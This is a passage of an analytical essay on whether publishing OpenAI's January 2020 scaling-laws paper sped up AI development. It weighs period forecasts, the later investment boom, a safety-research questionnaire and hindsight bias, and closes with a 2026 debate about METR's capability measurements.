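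An old argument also suggested that rivals would follow once they saw that something worked. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote after the Second World War that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. The January paper's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and did nothing that GPT-2 hadn't, so the paper was only a partial demonstration, which GPT-3 later completed.

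Other evidence suggested that companies would be slow to act on scaling results. They had ignored Baidu's scaling study for two years. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that computers powerful enough for advanced AI would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because institutions would reserve the big machines for more prestigious work such as physics. He expected advanced AI to arrive only when a machine costing about $1,000 was powerful enough to run it. AlexNet, a student's desktop project, fits his prediction well. OpenAI was the exception, and in January 2020 it was reasonable to doubt that others would soon follow.

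After GPT-3, two well-informed writers drew nearly opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He wrote that Google and DeepMind had the money, chips and people but lacked the conviction. On 26 October 2020 he noted that no comparable model since GPT-3 had exceeded even the size of Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model.

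Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, wrote in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* in late July 2020 that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million for compute and at most another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending roughly $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects, so he considered a billion-dollar language model "entirely plausible right now". He thought it required only that executives start thinking of language models as a product.

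Nine months later he described his post as shrill and said that much less had happened than he had feared. Convincing the people who controlled budgets had turned out to be much harder than he had thought. He still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a project ten times GPT-3's size within 18 months. That revised forecast was close. A year later, Google presented PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute.

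Gwern's forecast held for longer but failed more completely. By 2022 he agreed that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling. He had asked in his essay whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes" beside the question.

Two people who followed the field this closely differed so much even after GPT-3 that the authors could not have known in January how rivals would behave. They could have known that some imitation was likely, so any plan that depended on nobody copying the work was a bad one. But a forecast of a race involving nearly every large technology company would have been little better than a guess.

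### The size of the investment

No forecast from 2020 came near the later spending. Jones was the most alarmed of the writers discussed here, but the four biggest American builders now spend as much in about half a day as he considered plausible for one project.

Some people expected the opposite of a boom, and for a respectable reason. Between about 2018 and 2021 they took OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and worked out what this would soon cost. Starting from $5 million in 2020, and assuming that the price of an operation stays the same, the figures are:

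| Year | Doubling every 3.4 months | Growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2021 | $58 million | $20 million |
| 2022 | $660 million | $80 million |
| 2023 | $7.6 billion | $320 million |
| 2024 | $87 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2025 | $1 trillion | $5.1 billion |

The argument was that no company could spend a trillion dollars on one training run, so the trend had to stop by about 2025, and a new AI winter would follow unless AI had reached human level by then.

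The first half of the argument was sound. The trend had already broken, since GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, while doubling every 3.4 months would have meant several hundred times as much. The mistake was to assume that growth would more or less end if it could not continue at that rate. It continued at a slower rate, which companies could pay for. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022 at a cost of more than $100 million, is close to the figures in the right-hand column. Chinchilla's rule then showed that a budget divided well between model size and training data could buy more than the January paper had estimated, so each dollar went further than the argument implied.

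In January 2020 this reasoning would have made publication look safer than it was. An author who accepted it would have expected the forecast to be useful for only a few years, until budgets ran out.

### The budget rule

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its rule for dividing compute between model size and training data would fail at large scale, where its equations contradict each other. The rule was already a poor guide for models the size of GPT-3, which the paper did not recognize.

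Researchers could have found the errors in the January study at the time, because Porian's team later located them using models smaller than the study's largest. Baidu's results and Rosenfeld's equation also gave reason to suspect that a larger share of compute should go to training on more data. A sceptical reviewer could have asked for some short runs with the warm-up and batch size tuned to each model, but there is no known record of anyone doing so.

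The error may have held rivals back for a while, but the authors deserve no credit for that, because anyone deciding in January 2020 whether to publish had to assume the advice was good.

### What people asked after GPT-3

Later in 2020 a contributor to an online forum asked whether OpenAI was increasing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The contributor was comparing the real world with one in which OpenAI did not exist but its researchers worked elsewhere. The case against OpenAI was that it did far more capabilities research than safety research, kept advancing the state of the art, and drew people into the field through wonder or fear for their jobs. The case in its favour was that it had a strong safety team, restricted who could use its models, and produced results that might frighten people into working on safety.

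One contributor doubted that OpenAI had changed much. Nvidia had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built its larger one mainly to test software. Companies like these would keep making models bigger for ordinary commercial reasons, so OpenAI was at most a few years ahead of them. Another contributor replied that many companies could have taken this obvious route to better results years earlier but hadn't. In his view, building a large model depends on resources multiplied by fanaticism, and most organisations with ample resources had very little fanaticism.

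According to the longest answer, the question was so hard to discuss because people close to OpenAI know the most about it and have the most reason to be careful about what they say. Naming three researchers who are increasing risk is much more likely to cause trouble for the speaker than naming three who are reducing it. If so, the lack of public criticism in early 2020 is weaker evidence of approval than it seems.

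By then, others were asking whether such ideas should be shared at all. When Gwern argued in a forum comment that Google and DeepMind lacked OpenAI's belief in scale, one reader objected that he had in effect written a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. A moderator wanted to promote Jones's post but hesitated because it might encourage companies to scale recklessly. He promoted it after deciding that the idea was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, and that the post stressed the dangers and had already spread widely.

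Nobody is known to have asked whether the January paper should be published. The question matters more for the October paper. By then GPT-3 was on sale, Jones had warned that rivals might spend a billion dollars copying it, and safety researchers were debating in public whether OpenAI was making things worse. Henighan and colleagues still published the October paper, which extended the forecast to images, video and mathematics. The danger was easier to see than in January, but withholding the paper would have achieved less, because the GPT-3 paper had already made the main point public.

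In 2021 Beth Barnes, a safety researcher who later founded the research organisation METR, predicted that safety researchers would speed up AI quite a bit. But if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would add at most 10% to the effort. One person who makes this calculation still thinks it plausible that people interested in safety have advanced AI substantially, through direct capabilities work rather than as a by-product of safety research. The January paper doesn't fit neatly into either category. The calculation also treats all researchers as interchangeable, while the paper's ten authors had access to OpenAI's chips and worked for leaders who already believed in scale, so they were better placed than average researchers to speed up AI.

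### A safety questionnaire applied to the January paper

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a way to raise these questions before publishing. It calls a capability side effect a "capabilities externality". Suppose a researcher produces two new models from an existing one. Both score better on some measure of safety, but only the second is also more intelligent. Greater intelligence can help or harm safety, so the second model's overall effect is unclear. The paper therefore recommends measuring both safety and capability, for example by testing how well a model detects unusual inputs and how accurately it classifies ordinary images.

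Their paper ends with a questionnaire for authors. It did not exist in January 2020, but its questions on capabilities need no later knowledge. The table paraphrases them, with answers that draw only on what the authors could have known:

| Question | Answer in January 2020 | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It makes progress easier to forecast, so people can prepare. It measures no safety property. | The first sentence reassures and the second should worry. |
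| How might it hasten capabilities or serious risks? | Other laboratories could use the budget rule to train better models for the same money. | A warning, but about the wrong part of the paper |
| Does it advance tasks that ordinary capabilities research studies? | Yes, language modelling | A warning |
| Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, scalability or self-supervised learning? | Yes, with all four | The plainest warning |
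| In people, does general cognitive ability predict performance at the task? | Unclear. Reading and vocabulary scores do go with general ability, but nobody knew whether a model's loss meant anything similar. | Misleading, if the authors treated "unclear" as "no" |
| Does any gain in safety come from advancing capabilities or the study of AI? | Yes, because the benefit is a better understanding of how AI improves | A mild warning |

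Most of these answers point towards caution. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* even estimates the externality, at 65% less compute to reach a given loss using its rule, but includes no safety measurement to set against it. *The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3*, a newsletter issue from after GPT-3, makes the same point about scaling in general, that it "increases raw capabilities without improving alignment".

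A conscientious author concerned about hastening AI capabilities would probably have worried about the rule for allocating a compute budget, which looked like the practical part, and might have published the curves alone. But the rule turned out to be faulty, and the forecast from the curves had more influence on spending, so withholding the rule would have removed the less harmful part.

The opening question has a different weakness, because it asks authors for a story about their own work, and they are good at telling one. Someone who had spent two years building a platform for expert forecasts about AI complained that, at this level of abstraction, you can find a way that almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, whether or not it really does. "Forecasting helps society prepare" is an answer of that kind, which may be true but would look equally convincing if it were false.

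The questionnaire also doesn't distinguish large effects from small ones. Baidu's 2017 study, which the industry hardly reacted to, would get nearly the same answers, as would a great many other papers on language models from those years. An author who answered every question honestly in January 2020 would have learned that the paper was capabilities research by this standard, but not whether publishing it would speed up AI by days or by a year.

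Hendrycks and Mazeika also reply to two arguments that OpenAI's researchers used. The first is that studying safety requires more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important safety problems can be studied without them, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build better models. The second is that people with pure motives should race ahead. They answer that a large and lasting lead is highly doubtful, and that the resources might reduce risk more if they went into safety research.

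The second reply still looks right, given how quickly others matched GPT-3. The first depends on when the rest of the field would have acted. The claim that advancing general capabilities is obviously not neglected was true by 2022. In 2019, very few laboratories were ready to train a language model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so the wait might have lasted years. That would have delayed research on human feedback, but it would also have given everyone else more time to prepare.

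### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. It affects both sides of this case. Critics know the boom followed and assume the January paper made it foreseeable. Defenders point to how surprised everyone was and conclude that the paper's authors couldn't have known anything.

Within days of GPT-3's appearance, a reader accused nostalgebraist of hindsight bias. The reader asked what his experience would have led him to predict about a model with 175 billion parameters, and said that without a clear prediction he had no business calling the result unsurprising. He replied that he would have extrapolated from the earlier models, with 1.5, 8.3, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and expected better language modelling, with fine-tuned models still ahead on most tasks. The reader objected that this amounted to saying existing trends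 would continue to some unknown degree. That is a fair criticism of a prediction made after the event, but it doesn't apply to Kaplan and colleagues, who had published in January how much they expected language modelling to improve with model size.

Gwern says in one essay that only a few diehards in 2010 would have predicted the following decade, and also that he is shocked by how easily anyone could have foreseen it by listening to the right people. But in 2010 there was no reliable way to tell who the right people were, and Gwern himself had thought that the early advocates of scaling sounded like numerologists.

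He lists Dario Amodei among the diehards. This matters for judging the authors, because outsiders' surprise is a poor excuse for someone who wasn't surprised. Amodei had argued for years that scale was the main ingredient of intelligence. If he believed it, he had more reason than the average researcher to expect that a paper demonstrating it would have consequences.

One person who recalls the trillion-dollar argument calls it a good argument for its time, but says that those who predicted rapid progress were right and deserve the credit. Another who recalls it sees little sense in crediting people for being wrong for understandable reasons. Judging forecasters by whether they were right is a sensible way to decide whose forecasts to trust next time, but it is a bad way to judge a decision, because results depend on luck as well as care.

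A fairer test is to ask what probabilities a careful author might have written down in January 2020. Suppose it was 80% that the trend would continue, 90% that rivals could then exploit it, 40% that they would soon choose to, and 5% that spending would then reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. These numbers are invented, but they are not unreasonable for the time:

Rivals follow: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 29%

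Rivals follow and spending explodes: 0.29 × 0.05 ≈ 1.4%

Suppose that publication speeds up AI by two months if rivals follow, and by another ten months if spending explodes. Rivals following then adds about 17 days to the expected speed-up, and the boom adds only about 4. On these assumptions, the authors had a reason for caution even if they could not foresee the boom, because most of the expected speed-up came from the predictable effect that some rivals would read the paper and build larger models a little sooner.

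### The same judgement about METR

A dispute from 2026 shows that this judgement has hardly become easier. METR measures what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. METR's plot of this measure over time shows a rising line, which people use to forecast when AI will do days or weeks of work unaided.

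In an online discussion of whether safety work speeds up AI, one participant cited Barnes's 2021 comment as a prediction that had held up well. A critic replied that Barnes was now making a very similar mistake by underestimating how much METR contributes to acceleration. The critic argued that the people who speed AI up most are those who think independently about what advanced AI will look like, because they lay out a conceptual roadmap that others, and often they themselves, then follow. According to the critic, most researchers who now talk about human-level AI do so because it has become respectable, and they are much worse at working out what comes next. The critic also thought that any assessment of the safety community's effect should include its help in creating OpenAI and Anthropic.

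The first participant doubted that safety work still speeds AI up as much as it once did, though they did not defend METR in particular. Safety researchers had a large effect in the past because hardly anyone else took human-level AI seriously, so they were a large share of the few people working towards it. Now that the idea is widespread, persuading one more person changes little. The participant was willing to change their mind, but wanted better theoretical arguments or some data.

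Two differences between METR and the 2020 authors favour publishing. METR publishes a trend but no training method, so developers learn nothing from its graphs about how to train a better model. Companies also already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the field and test their own models, so fewer decisions can depend on METR's results. However, METR's measure is much closer to commercial value than loss is, which counts against publishing. An investor can put a price on a day of skilled work more easily than on a 3% lower loss.

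Investment memos and laboratory plans would show whether anyone has raised a budget because of METR's graph, but few outsiders see them. The same lack of access makes it hard to measure the influence of the January 2020 paper.
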